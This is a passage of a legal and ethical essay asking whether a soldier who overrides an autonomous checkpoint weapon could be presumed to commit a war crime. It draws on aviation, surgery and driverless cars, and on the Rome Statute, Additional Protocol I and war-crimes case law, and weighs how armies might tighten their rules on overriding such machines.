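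Research robots can do more. According to the same review, robots supervised by a surgeon have matched or surpassed experts in the precision and consistency of some stitching. In July 2025, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had performed a major part of a gallbladder removal without human help, on pig organs outside the body. The robot clipped the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the body and cut between the clips, a procedure the team divided into 17 tasks. It had learned from recordings of people doing the same work, and it succeeded with all eight gallbladders, although it was slower than a surgeon.

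*ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for training robots on these 17 tasks, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from operations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. The demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes, so that a robot can learn what to do when a movement goes wrong.

Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive engineering but weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. The organs also did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes the field's evidence as fragmented across simulations, demonstrations of particular tasks and limited clinical studies.

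A surgeon overriding a better autonomous machine is therefore still hypothetical, as is a soldier doing so. Anderson and Waxman expected people to get used to safer robot surgery and then demand the same in war, but surgery cannot yet provide that example.

### A collision that changed the rules

In aviation, overriding a machine did become a breach of the rules. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations. He noticed the danger when the planes were less than a minute apart and told the Tupolev to descend.

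Both planes carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. Seconds after the controller spoke, the Tupolev's system instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either instruction, told the Tupolev's crew again to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board died, many of them schoolchildren.

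The Tupolev's crew had not clearly broken a rule. German investigators found that the international rules about TCAS, and the national and airline rules based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets the international rules, clarified them in November 2003. A pilot must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

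The duty to follow TCAS is the best real example of a duty to obey a machine, but much of the reason for it is specific to TCAS. The systems on two planes coordinate by radio so that one climbs while the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite of what his system instructs defeats both systems, because the other crew is relying on him to follow it. A soldier at a checkpoint who stops his machine from firing usually doesn't disrupt a manoeuvre that someone else has already begun.

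Obeying TCAS also does little harm when the system is wrong, because the plane climbs or descends unnecessarily and then returns to its course, whereas a soldier who obeys a false alarm at a checkpoint may kill a family. The aviation rule is therefore a better model for a duty to hold fire when the machine withholds fire than for a duty to shoot when it identifies a target, since a soldier who holds fire can often look again.

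The Tupolev's captain was following an instruction from someone with authority, not simply trusting his own judgement over the machine's. His position was closer to that of a soldier whose officer orders him to shoot at a car that the machine has classified as harmless. ICAO dealt with this conflict by telling pilots and controllers in advance which instruction comes first. It would be unfair to punish a soldier for resolving such a conflict wrongly if his army had never told him how.

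Criminal punishment fell mostly on people who had not been in either cockpit or at the radar screen. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. The company had tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Similarly, the officers who arranged a badly run checkpoint may be more to blame than the guard.

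The TCAS rule also covers only one device. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The pilots tried to counteract it but could not save the planes, and 346 people died. Before the first crash, Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Those crews needed to override the software as quickly as possible, so even in aviation, pilots cannot always defer to automation.

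### Whether safer cars would make driving wrong

In 2017 Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that safer driverless cars could make human driving wrong. We think it is wrong to drive drunk because a drunk driver puts other people at much greater risk than a sober one. If driverless cars became much safer than sober people, a sober person who chose to drive would be putting others at a similar kind of risk. Sparrow and Howard argue that it should then be illegal for people to drive, and that until then it would be wrong to sell driverless cars.

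Suppose a driver over the alcohol limit is three times as likely to hit a pedestrian as a sober driver, and a sober driver is three times as likely to do so as a driverless car. Replacing a sober driver with the car would then reduce the risk by the same proportion as replacing a drunk driver with a sober one. One could reply that the absolute risks matter as well as the ratio. If sober drivers already hit very few people, cutting that number to a third saves fewer lives than keeping drunk drivers off the road.

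Driving is in one way a better comparison for war than medicine, because a pedestrian never agreed to the risk. But Sparrow and Howard's argument is mainly about who should drive at all, and the military counterpart is whether an army should post soldiers or machines. The argument's implications are less clear for a passenger who grabs the wheel because he has seen a child the car may not have detected.

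The comparison also shows one way that taking a risk can become a crime without anyone intending harm. A drunk driver can go to prison even if he hits nobody. But legislators made drunk driving a specific offence, separate from murder, with a limit that police can measure and drivers know about in advance. Someone who wanted to punish reckless overrides could propose a similar offence, which would be very different from presuming that the soldier had committed a war crime.

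### What changes at the checkpoint

Even if overriding a better machine became a fault in medicine, the soldier's situation would differ in several ways:

| | Medicine | Air collisions | Driving | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the people at risk agreed to it? | Usually | Passengers have, in general terms | Pedestrians have not | Drivers have not |
| Must the decision-maker act for their benefit? | Yes | Yes | No, but he must take care | No, but he must take precautions to spare civilians |
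| Does someone try to fool the machine? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| What usually follows from carelessness? | Compensation | Retraining, or loss of a licence | Compensation, sometimes prosecution | Military discipline |

A patient can choose whether to let the machine decide. Berz counts an informed refusal as a good reason for a doctor not to use an AI system that official guidance recommends. The driver at the checkpoint has no such choice. If he did, he would presumably require both the soldier and the machine to agree before either fired at him. His lack of consent is therefore a reason to fault a soldier who fires when the machine refuses, but not one who holds fire.

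The doctor's duty to benefit the patient makes an even larger difference. A doctor can fail a patient by operating unnecessarily or by missing a tumour, so overriding a machine in either direction can be malpractice. The radiologist in the NEJM AI experiment dismissed a correct alarm, which is the medical equivalent of overriding a weapon to hold fire. Participants blamed him because his decision hurt the patient he was there to help.

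A soldier who wrongly holds fire may let down the people he was guarding, but he had no duty to help the bomber. Only a soldier who fires against the machine's advice closely resembles a surgeon who operates on a healthy patient against such advice.

The surgery comparison also assumes someone has shown that the machine works. Medical researchers can test software on thousands of scans, and a body such as NICE, which didn't build the software and has no stake in its success, can then assess the results. Even these data have limits. Froomkin and colleagues note that hospitals usually train software on the judgements of expert doctors, because few databases record which patients turned out to have cancer. An army generally tests its own weapons, often in secret, so a soldier could reasonably ask for better evidence than the army's own assurance that the machine works.

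Doctors and soldiers also find out about their mistakes at different speeds. Froomkin and colleagues point out that a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour learns of the false alarm fairly quickly, while a missed cancer may take much longer to show. At a checkpoint, a missed bomber may reveal himself within seconds, but a mistaken shot may leave a burnt car and no clear evidence of what was in it. A machine that learned from such records could get better at stopping bombers without getting better at sparing families, and its overall record would overstate its accuracy.

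A machine's good record from last month is weaker evidence in war than in a hospital or an airliner, because an enemy studies the machine and adapts. A tumour doesn't change its appearance because a hospital has bought new software. TCAS even depends on cooperation, because it queries the transponders of other aircraft, and civilian crews want those to reply correctly. In war, crews may switch their transponders off or make them send a false code. The Vincennes crew misread a transponder reply even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

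Malpractice is normally a civil wrong. The patient has to show only that negligence probably caused the injury, and an insurer or hospital often pays. The standard is objective, so a doctor can be negligent even if he honestly believed he was right and did his best. English courts can convict a doctor of manslaughter, but only for exceptionally bad conduct. A surgeon who overrode a better machine and killed a patient would therefore usually face a claim for compensation and perhaps lose his licence. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so carelessness is usually not enough.

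Statistics cannot easily fill that gap. If soldiers who override the machine and fire nearly always shoot civilians, an army has a strong reason to forbid such shots, but that figure does not show a court what this soldier saw or believed. Berz would not accept averages alone even in a civil case.

The closest wartime equivalent of a malpractice suit would be the family suing the army for letting a soldier shoot at a car that the army's machine had classified as harmless. The army could owe the family compensation, and could change its training or take the soldier off the checkpoint, without anyone having to prove that he had committed a war crime.

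## Whether an override could be a war crime under existing law

To convict the soldier of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove much more than the family would in a claim for compensation, including what the soldier knew or intended when he fired. Existing law allows the override to be called a "presumptive war crime" only in the weaker senses of the phrase, though it sounds like a way to avoid having to prove all this.

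### What "presumptive war crime" could mean

The phrase could mean any of these:

- An override normally deserves an investigation.
- A court may treat an override as evidence that the soldier knew he was attacking civilians.
- A court must find the soldier guilty unless he produces evidence that he is innocent.

It would be reasonable to investigate every shot that a soldier fires against the machine's judgement. With the error rates we assumed for our checkpoint, about 99.5% of the cars he fires on then are harmless, so an investigator would usually find that he had shot at civilians. But an investigation doesn't imply guilt. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor needs a reasonable basis to open an investigation, but judges must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

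Courts also often infer what people were thinking from what they did, because they usually have no better way to find out. The Elements of Crimes, which the Court's member states adopted to help its judges apply the Statute, allow judges to infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances. An override could be one of those facts. But the judges would have to acquit if the evidence left a reasonable possibility that the soldier had made an honest mistake.

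The International Criminal Court could not presume that a soldier who overrode a machine had committed a war crime. Article 66 of the Rome Statute presumes everyone innocent and puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor. Article 67(1)(i) also protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". A rebuttable presumption of guilt would impose an onus of rebuttal, even if a little evidence were enough to defeat it.

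The International Criminal Court handles few cases, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it. National courts and courts-martial would try most soldiers, and their rules differ. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1988 that criminal laws can include presumptions, but governments must keep them within reasonable limits that reflect what is at stake and protect the rights of the defence. The French case concerned a man who had collected a trunk containing cannabis at an airport. A presumption about smuggling is much easier to justify under this test than one about a war crime, for which the International Criminal Court can impose life imprisonment.

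A presumption of guilt could convict many honest soldiers. Suppose that soldiers fire on 1,000 cars against the machine's judgement and that 995 of the cars are harmless. In 20 of those 995 cases the soldier knew the car was harmless, and in the other 975 he honestly thought it carried a bomb. If half of the honest soldiers could not produce convincing evidence of their belief, the court would convict about 488 of them along with the 20 murderers. These numbers are invented, but honest soldiers would probably often lack evidence, because they had only seconds to decide and perhaps nobody else saw what they saw.

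### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute lists two crimes that a soldier might commit by firing on the car:

| Crime | What he must do | What he must intend or know |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | Direct an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities | He intends civilians to be the object of the attack |
| Clearly excessive attack, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Launch an attack that will harm civilians incidentally | He knows that the harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage he expects |

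Both entries come from the list for wars between states. The Statute's list for civil wars includes attacking civilians but not clearly excessive attacks. At a checkpoint in a war against insurgents, the Court could therefore try a soldier for deliberately shooting a family, but perhaps not for shooting at a real bomber when he knew it would kill far too many people in the bus queue.

Article 30 defines intent and knowledge for crimes that do not set their own standard. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows a fact if he is aware of it. The word "will" matters because a soldier who thinks the car might hold a family is not yet aware that it does.

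Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts clears the soldier if it left him without the required intent or knowledge. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that he made a ridiculous one. A mistake about the law is usually not a defence. If he knew the car held a family but thought the law allowed him to shoot anyone who ignored a stop sign, he could still be guilty.

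Neither crime's definition mentions machines. Article 22 forbids the judges to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to interpret any ambiguity in favour of the accused. They therefore could not punish someone for overriding a better machine on the grounds that doing so resembles attacking civilians.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Suppose the soldier thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the car holds a family, and fires without looking again. He is reckless, because he recognises a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, although lawyers disagree about whether the Statute covers someone who foresees a risk to civilians and accepts it.

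Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, may be harsher on him. Under Article 85, attacking civilians "wilfully" is a grave breach, a kind of war crime, if the attack kills or seriously injures someone. The leading interpretation comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo while their snipers and artillery attacked the city's residents. In 2003 the trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence.

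If the soldier fires and kills a family, the two treaties could lead to these results:

| What the soldier believed | Rome Statute | Protocol, as the Galić judges read it |
|---|---|---|
| The car held a family | War crime | War crime |
| The car almost certainly held a family | War crime | War crime |
| The car might well hold a family, but he didn't care | Probably not a war crime | War crime |
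| The car held a bomb, though he was careless to think so | Not a war crime | Probably not a war crime |
| The car held a bomb, and he had good reason to think so | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

The fourth row is uncertain under the Protocol because the Galić judges also asked whether an attacker "should have been aware" that his victims were civilians, a standard that sounds closer to negligence.

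The same judges considered how the Protocol's rule that people must be treated as civilians in case of doubt applies at trial. They still required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's position could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. The rule therefore does not require accused soldiers to prove their innocence.

The American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people in October 2015, shows how much the choice between these standards can matter. According to the US military's investigation, the gunship's targeting system first directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

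This is one of the closest real cases to overriding a machine in order to fire, although the system only located coordinates and did not warn anyone about a hospital. In 2016 the military disciplined 16 people and accepted that some of them had broken the law of war. It said this was not a war crime because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Some critics replied that recklessness could be enough, which was a reasonable argument under the Protocol's standard but a much weaker one under the Rome Statute's.

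### Stopping a machine that would fire

A soldier who stops the machine has not directed or launched an attack, so he has not done what either of the Statute's two crimes requires. His state of mind doesn't matter unless the prosecutor can charge him with another crime.

The law may require a soldier to stop the machine. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the machine is about to fire on a car and the soldier sees two children in the back seat, he has a duty to press the stop button. A court that presumed him guilty because he overrode the machine would punish him for obeying the law of war.

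Suppose instead that he has doubts, stops the machine, and turns out to be wrong. The car reaches the checkpoint and explodes, killing ten people in the bus queue. The bomber has committed a war crime by attacking civilians, but the soldier probably has not. The Protocol requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks, but that duty belongs to the side as a whole, and neglecting it is not a crime under the Statute. The soldier also didn't know that the bomb would go off. He stopped the machine because he thought the car might be harmless.

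His army could still try him for disobeying an order or neglecting his duty, and a military court might take ten deaths very seriously. If his officer had ordered him never to interfere with the machine, but he could see the children, that order would conflict with the duty to cancel the attack. He would have a much weaker defence against a charge of disobedience if he had no reason for doubt and stopped the machine because he disliked computers.

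Stopping the machine could make a soldier a war criminal in one kind of case. Suppose he knows that the driver of a car is a bomber, wants the people in a queue ahead to die, and turns off the machine to let the car through. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who assists a crime for the purpose of making it easier to commit, so he could be guilty as an accomplice. His guilt would depend on that purpose, and he would be just as guilty if he helped the bomber by opening a gate.

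### Firing when the machine would not

Suppose that the machine locks its gun and displays a warning that the car holds two adults and two children. The soldier overrides the lock, fires, and kills all four. If he believed the warning, this is a clear case of attacking civilians. Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) likewise treats deliberately killing civilians with any autonomous weapon as an ordinary war crime, however sophisticated the weapon is.

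The soldier might instead say that he saw the warning and thought it was wrong. This could easily be true, since people usually override a machine because they disagree with it. The Vincennes crew had accurate altitude readings on their displays, yet investigators did not conclude that any of them knew the plane was an airliner.

Firing after a warning is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks, because the machine warns honest and murderous soldiers alike. Suppose 100 soldiers are about to shoot at harmless cars. Two know the cars are harmless, and the other 98 believe they carry bombs. All of them see a warning, and three-quarters of the honest soldiers change their minds. The other 24 or 25 still fire, as do the two murderers. Only about 8% of the soldiers who fired knew the cars were harmless, compared with 2% of those who had been about to fire. A soldier who fires despite the warning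 is therefore about four times as likely to be guilty, but this is still far from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The prosecutor would need evidence that he had read and believed the warning. The details could point either way:

| Evidence | Suggests that he knew | Suggests that he did not |
|---|---|---|
| What the warning showed | An image of two children | Only the words "do not fire" |
| How long he had | It was on the screen for ten seconds | It appeared 0.2 seconds before he fired |
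| What he knew about the machine | It had been right about every car that week | It had missed two bombers that week |
| What he saw himself | The car had stopped and a door was open | The car was speeding up and a wire hung from the boot |
| What he told others | "It's a family, but I'm sick of this" | "Get down, he's got a bomb" |

The soldier could use the evidence in the last column to rebut the inference, but he would not have to. Article 67(1)(g) gives him the right to remain silent and forbids the judges to treat his silence as evidence of guilt. If the prosecutor could prove only the warning and the deaths, the soldier should be acquitted even if he said nothing. Under a presumption of guilt, he would be convicted unless he rebutted it.

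An officer's order to ignore the machine and shoot would not necessarily protect the soldier who obeyed it. Article 33 of the Rome Statute would excuse him only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The last two conditions would be very hard to meet if his screen clearly showed two children. If it showed only that the machine had withheld fire, he might reasonably assume that the officer had information the machine lacked.

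A soldier who avoids a criminal conviction may still have broken the law of war. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. If the soldier had time to look at the warning and chose not to, he probably breached that duty. Wolf thinks the duty is probably customary law too, which would bind states that have not joined the Protocol. But Bo points out that neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a crime in itself.

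That duty also concerns people far from the checkpoint. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that armies select targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, so people do part of the selecting even when the weapon is autonomous. If engineers had defined "car bomb" so loosely that it included taxis with gas tanks, checking only what the soldier did in the last few seconds would miss the most important mistake.

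### When the machine refuses because of bystanders

The machine might identify the car as carrying a bomb, as the soldier does, but hold fire because an explosion would probably kill eight people in the bus queue. If the soldier overrides it and fires, and eight people die, the prosecutor would have to rely on the crime of launching a clearly excessive attack, because the soldier was not attacking the people in the queue.

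The machine's estimate would help to prove that the person who overrode it expected civilian deaths, but not that he considered them clearly excessive. If he thought the bomb would otherwise reach a barracks and kill 40 soldiers, many people would find his decision defensible. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes requires the accused to have made that value judgement himself, based on the information he had, which makes the prosecutor's task even harder. If the machine is set not to fire whenever its estimate is above three civilian deaths, the fact that it didn't fire shows only that the estimate was above three.

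Under Article 31(1)(c) of the Statute, a soldier is also not criminally responsible if he acts reasonably and proportionately to defend another person from an imminent and unlawful use of force. He would have to explain why it was reasonable to fire despite the estimate of eight deaths, perhaps because the car was about to reach a crowd much larger than the queue. Showing that his unit was conducting a defensive operation would not be enough.

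### When the override kills a lawful target

Suppose the machine classifies the car as harmless, the soldier fires anyway, and the car turns out to be carrying a bomb. The driver was taking a direct part in hostilities, so the soldier has not killed a protected civilian. The machine's mistake does not change that. If nobody else is hurt, the soldier has at most disobeyed an order or failed to verify his target properly.

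His beliefs could still matter. If he thought the car held a family and fired because he wanted to kill them, he shot a bomber only by luck. Article 25(3)(f) punishes attempts that fail "because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions", which seems to describe him. It is less certain that a court would convict him, since his shot never endangered a civilian and judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly. A prosecutor would also be unlikely to learn his motive unless he had told someone.

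An enemy fighter can also stop being a lawful target. If the machine refuses to fire because a man in uniform has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, a soldier who knows this and shoots him commits the separate crime of killing a surrendered combatant. A prosecutor would therefore need to prove the victim's situation when he was shot as well as which side he was on.

### Letting the machine fire

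A soldier might also fail to override the machine when he sees it preparing to shoot a family and has time to stop it. Bo argues that this failure could be a war crime. According to an earlier summary of her work by the Asser Institute, she expects failures to stop a supervised weapon to be among the most common situations when armies deploy such weapons.

The treaties describe war crimes as things people do, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack, which makes them difficult to apply to a failure to act. Bo's solution is a doctrine called commission by omission, under which someone who fails in a legal duty to prevent a harm can be as guilty as someone who causes it. The Asser Institute (2023) gives the example of a person who lets someone drown when he could easily have saved them. A lifeguard would be a better example, because the doctrine requires a legal duty to act, which many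 legal systems do not impose on a passer-by.

For the soldier at the checkpoint, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies to the people carrying it out, and not only to their commanders.
2. A soldier who supervises an autonomous weapon is one of those people.
3. He is able to stop the weapon in time.
4. He knows that the weapon is about to attack civilians, and he lets it.
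5. He is therefore responsible for the attack, as if he had fired the gun.

Bo acknowledges that the second step is open to challenge, because watching a machine is different from carrying out an attack. The objection seems stronger if the soldier only happens to be nearby than if the army posted him there to operate the stop button.

The third step will often be false. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo treats the capacity to act as a condition of responsibility. If the machine gives the soldier one second to respond and he needs two to recognise the children and press the button, he has done nothing wrong. An army that built its machines this way would in effect protect its soldiers from prosecution and leave the people in the cars without a meaningful safeguard.

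The argument is also stronger under some laws than others. Most national criminal codes allow a crime to be committed by omission, and Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted a proposed one, and Bo reports that scholars disagree about what the deletion means. The Protocol's crime requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute's requires "directing" an attack, and it is easier to say that a person caused a death by doing nothing than that he directed an attack by doing nothing.

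Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* that the person who uses an autonomous weapon always performs the attack, even when the weapon hits something he did not intend. The prosecutor would then not have to explain how an omission can count as an attack, because the soldier attacked when he used the weapon. But the soldier may have switched it on at six in the evening, expecting it to shoot only bombers, and learned about the children at nine. The prosecutor would still have to connect what he knew at nine with what he did at six. Bo's theory handles this more directly because it treats his failure to act at nine as the crime.

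A soldier who let the machine fire would probably say that he had trusted it. This is more believable the better the machine's record is, since he may have thought it had detected a bomb he could not see. His defence would be weaker if he had recognised the driver, or if the army had taught him that at checkpoints like this one, the car is harmless about 98% of the time when the machine would fire and the soldier would not. If he knew that and still let it fire, he would have come quite close to knowing that it was about to kill civilians.

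Existing law is therefore almost the opposite of a presumption against all overrides. A soldier who presses the stop button in good faith is unlikely to commit a war crime, even if he is wrong, but he may commit one by deliberately refusing to press it.

### When an officer answers for the override

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, makes officers criminally responsible for crimes they should have prevented or punished. Some lawyers have suggested applying it to autonomous weapons, so that an officer would answer for a machine's "crimes" as he does for a soldier's. They point out that he can withdraw a machine from the battlefield or restrict it to a particular area, much as he can with troops.

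Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinate. Officers make the same decisions about autonomous weapons as about every other weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. The International Criminal Court assesses a commander's effective control using factors such as his power to promote, discipline or investigate the people under him, which make little sense for a machine. Command responsibility also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a war crime requires.

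The doctrine of command responsibility applies to an officer whose soldiers override machines. Suppose a guard overrides a machine six times in a month, each time firing on a family after the machine refuses to, and tells his friends he doesn't care who is in the cars. His officer receives the machine's logs every evening but never opens them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible if he "should have known" about his soldiers' crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. That is a lower standard than the one for the guard, who must have acted with intent and knowledge.

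But the officer is responsible only if the guard has committed a crime. If the guard honestly believed that all six cars carried bombs, he committed no war crime, and the officer is not responsible for one, even though the officer kept an incompetent guard at the checkpoint and ignored the evidence. The victims' families might find this hard to accept, since the officer had a month to prevent the deaths and the guard had only seconds. The army could discipline the officer, and the state could owe the families reparations for any violation of the law of war.

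### Machine records as evidence

After an ordinary shooting, investigators may have little evidence except the soldier's word and a burnt car. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note that digital logs could help investigators trace who did what. In our checkpoint example, a log could show when the warning appeared, whether the soldier acknowledged it, and which rule he disabled. This could help convict a murderer, or clear an honest soldier by showing that the warning came too late for him to read.

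They add that it can be hard to tell why a learning machine produced a particular output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that if a weapon's functioning can change after activation, so that its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful. A refusal from such a machine would also be poor evidence against a soldier who overrode it, because he could not have known what the refusal meant.

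The army will control most of the evidence and may want to keep it secret. Under Article 67(2) of the Statute, the prosecutor must give the defence any evidence he holds that tends to show innocence, but he may not have the logs either. If a state withholds relevant information for national security reasons, Article 72(7) allows the judges to draw whatever inference is appropriate. They might infer that the missing records would have confirmed the soldier's claim that the machine often failed to recognise bombers. Military courts may have weaker rules about withheld evidence.

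If algorithms' estimates lead to routine litigation over proportionality, as Anderson and Waxman predicted, civilians could benefit, because the trials might expose commanders who ignored high estimates of civilian harm. But the threat of litigation could also encourage a commander to follow an estimate he thought was wrong, because a decision consistent with the estimate would be easier to defend.

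Anderson and Waxman also doubted a British proposal to hold the last person who gave a command responsible for what an autonomous system did. They expected courts either to excuse almost anyone who had relied on the system's design or to impose strict liability, holding a person liable even without fault. They questioned whether courts would choose strict liability. Their prediction about reliance is plausible for a soldier who lets the machine fire, but a soldier who overrides it could not use that excuse, because he did not rely on the design.

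The trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, shows how a technical threshold can mislead a court. In 2011 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him, partly because shells had landed in the town of Knin more than 200 metres from any target the trial judges considered legitimate. They treated 200 metres as the limit of normal artillery error, and shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges overturned the conviction after finding that the trial judges had not adequately explained how they arrived at the 200-metre limit. A prosecutor who relied on the fact that a machine would not fire below 90% certainty would have to justify that threshold and explain why a soldier who fired at 85% had committed a crime.

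## How the rules on human override could change

Existing law does not require a soldier to obey a machine, but new equipment sometimes creates new duties. The nearest precedent is an argument that an army able to use precision weapons must use them.

### The precedent of precision weapons

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Means are weapons, and methods include the angle and timing of an attack. For example, an army might expect an unguided bomb on a radio mast to kill five civilians and a guided one to kill one. Even if five deaths would not be excessive, the army should use the guided bomb if feasible.

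Whether a commander must use an AI system depends largely on what "feasible" means. Grimal and Pollard explain in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that lawyers usually define it, following a treaty on landmines, as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. An army with ten guided bombs may therefore save them for targets in a city and drop unguided ones on a depot in the desert. Grimal and Pollard accept that a commander does not have to use a weapon just because it would reduce civilian harm. But they argue that he will sometimes have to use an AI system, because choosing a more harmful option when using the system was feasible would breach his duty to take precautions.

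The United States has not joined the Protocol. As far as Anderson and Waxman knew in 2012, its military regarded choosing the most discriminating weapon over a less discriminating lawful one as "humanitarian policy, and not law". An army can change its policy when it runs short of guided bombs, and a pilot does not violate the law of war merely by ignoring the policy.

Anderson and Waxman connect this to a disagreement about whether the law should demand more of richer armies. Under "parity of rules", the same absolute rules bind both sides, while under "parity of capabilities", each side must do what its equipment allows. In their understanding, the United States accepts only the first as binding law. One worry about the second is that a militia could excuse firing rockets it cannot aim by saying it has nothing better. Article 57 partly avoids this problem because it requires more of armies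 that have more options, while the ban on indiscriminate attacks stays the same for everyone.

If using better weapons is only a matter of policy, an army is allowed to leave the checkpoint machine in a warehouse. On Grimal and Pollard's view, the army may have to use the machine if it works in that town and no other unit needs it more. But neither view requires a guard to let the machine fire. The article is about reducing the harm that attacks do to civilians, and a guard who stops an attack prevents all the harm it would have done to them. The article is more relevant to a guard who fires after the machine has decided not to. Even then, it requires him to look at the machine's classification if he has time, not to accept it.

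### A duty to spare soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that states have a duty to use drones instead of piloted aircraft, mainly for the sake of the pilots. His argument is roughly this:

1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk if a safer method would achieve the same worthwhile goal.
2. A drone can carry out some missions as well as a piloted aircraft can.
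3. If such a mission is justified, the state should therefore send the drone.

The duty disappears if the drone is worse at fighting justly, for instance because its crew cannot tell civilians from fighters as well as a pilot could.

For autonomous weapons, this would favour replacing average guards with our checkpoint machine, but not replacing well-trained guards, who fire on fewer harmless cars than it does. But a gun that a soldier controls from a bunker would protect him just as well, so Strawser's principle is a reason to move him away from the road, but not necessarily to let the machine decide. Strawser discussed the possible objection that using drones could lead to autonomous weapons. Five years later he was one of the three philosophers who argued that such weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

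Once the soldier is in the bunker, deferring to the machine does not make him safer. His army can also ask him to wait longer before he fires, because a bomb at the barrier would no longer kill him.

### From optional advice to a criminal rule

An army that came to trust its machines could tighten its rules on override gradually. A possible sequence would be:

| Rule | What it means for the soldier | What the army would need first |
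|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | He may ignore the machine | Tests showing that its advice is useful at this kind of checkpoint |
| Recorded reasons | He explains afterwards why he departed from its advice | Logs that nobody can alter, and staff who read them |
| Second approval | He may not fire against a warning until someone else agrees | Known error rates, a fast connection and an approver who judges separately |
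| Disciplinary presumption | He loses his post unless he had a good reason to fire against the warning | Independent trials in which the machine beat trained soldiers, and a list of reasons that count as good |
| Criminal rule | He can go to prison | A law that defines the offence in advance, and courts that can see the logs |

When a soldier stops the machine from firing, it makes sense to go no further than the second rule. His reasons may reveal a fault, such as the machine's mistake about taxis with gas tanks, and he will probably give them more honestly if they can't be used against him. American pilots have similar protection. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty.

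Recording reasons takes little effort, but it can easily become a formality. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised warnings about drug safety. Someone who dismisses warnings that often will probably stop thinking about the reasons he enters. With the error rates we assumed for our checkpoint, the machine and the average soldier would disagree about 16 of every 1,000 cars. An officer could read the 16 explanations that a busy checkpoint might produce each day, but an army with 300 such checkpoints would produce nearly 5,000.

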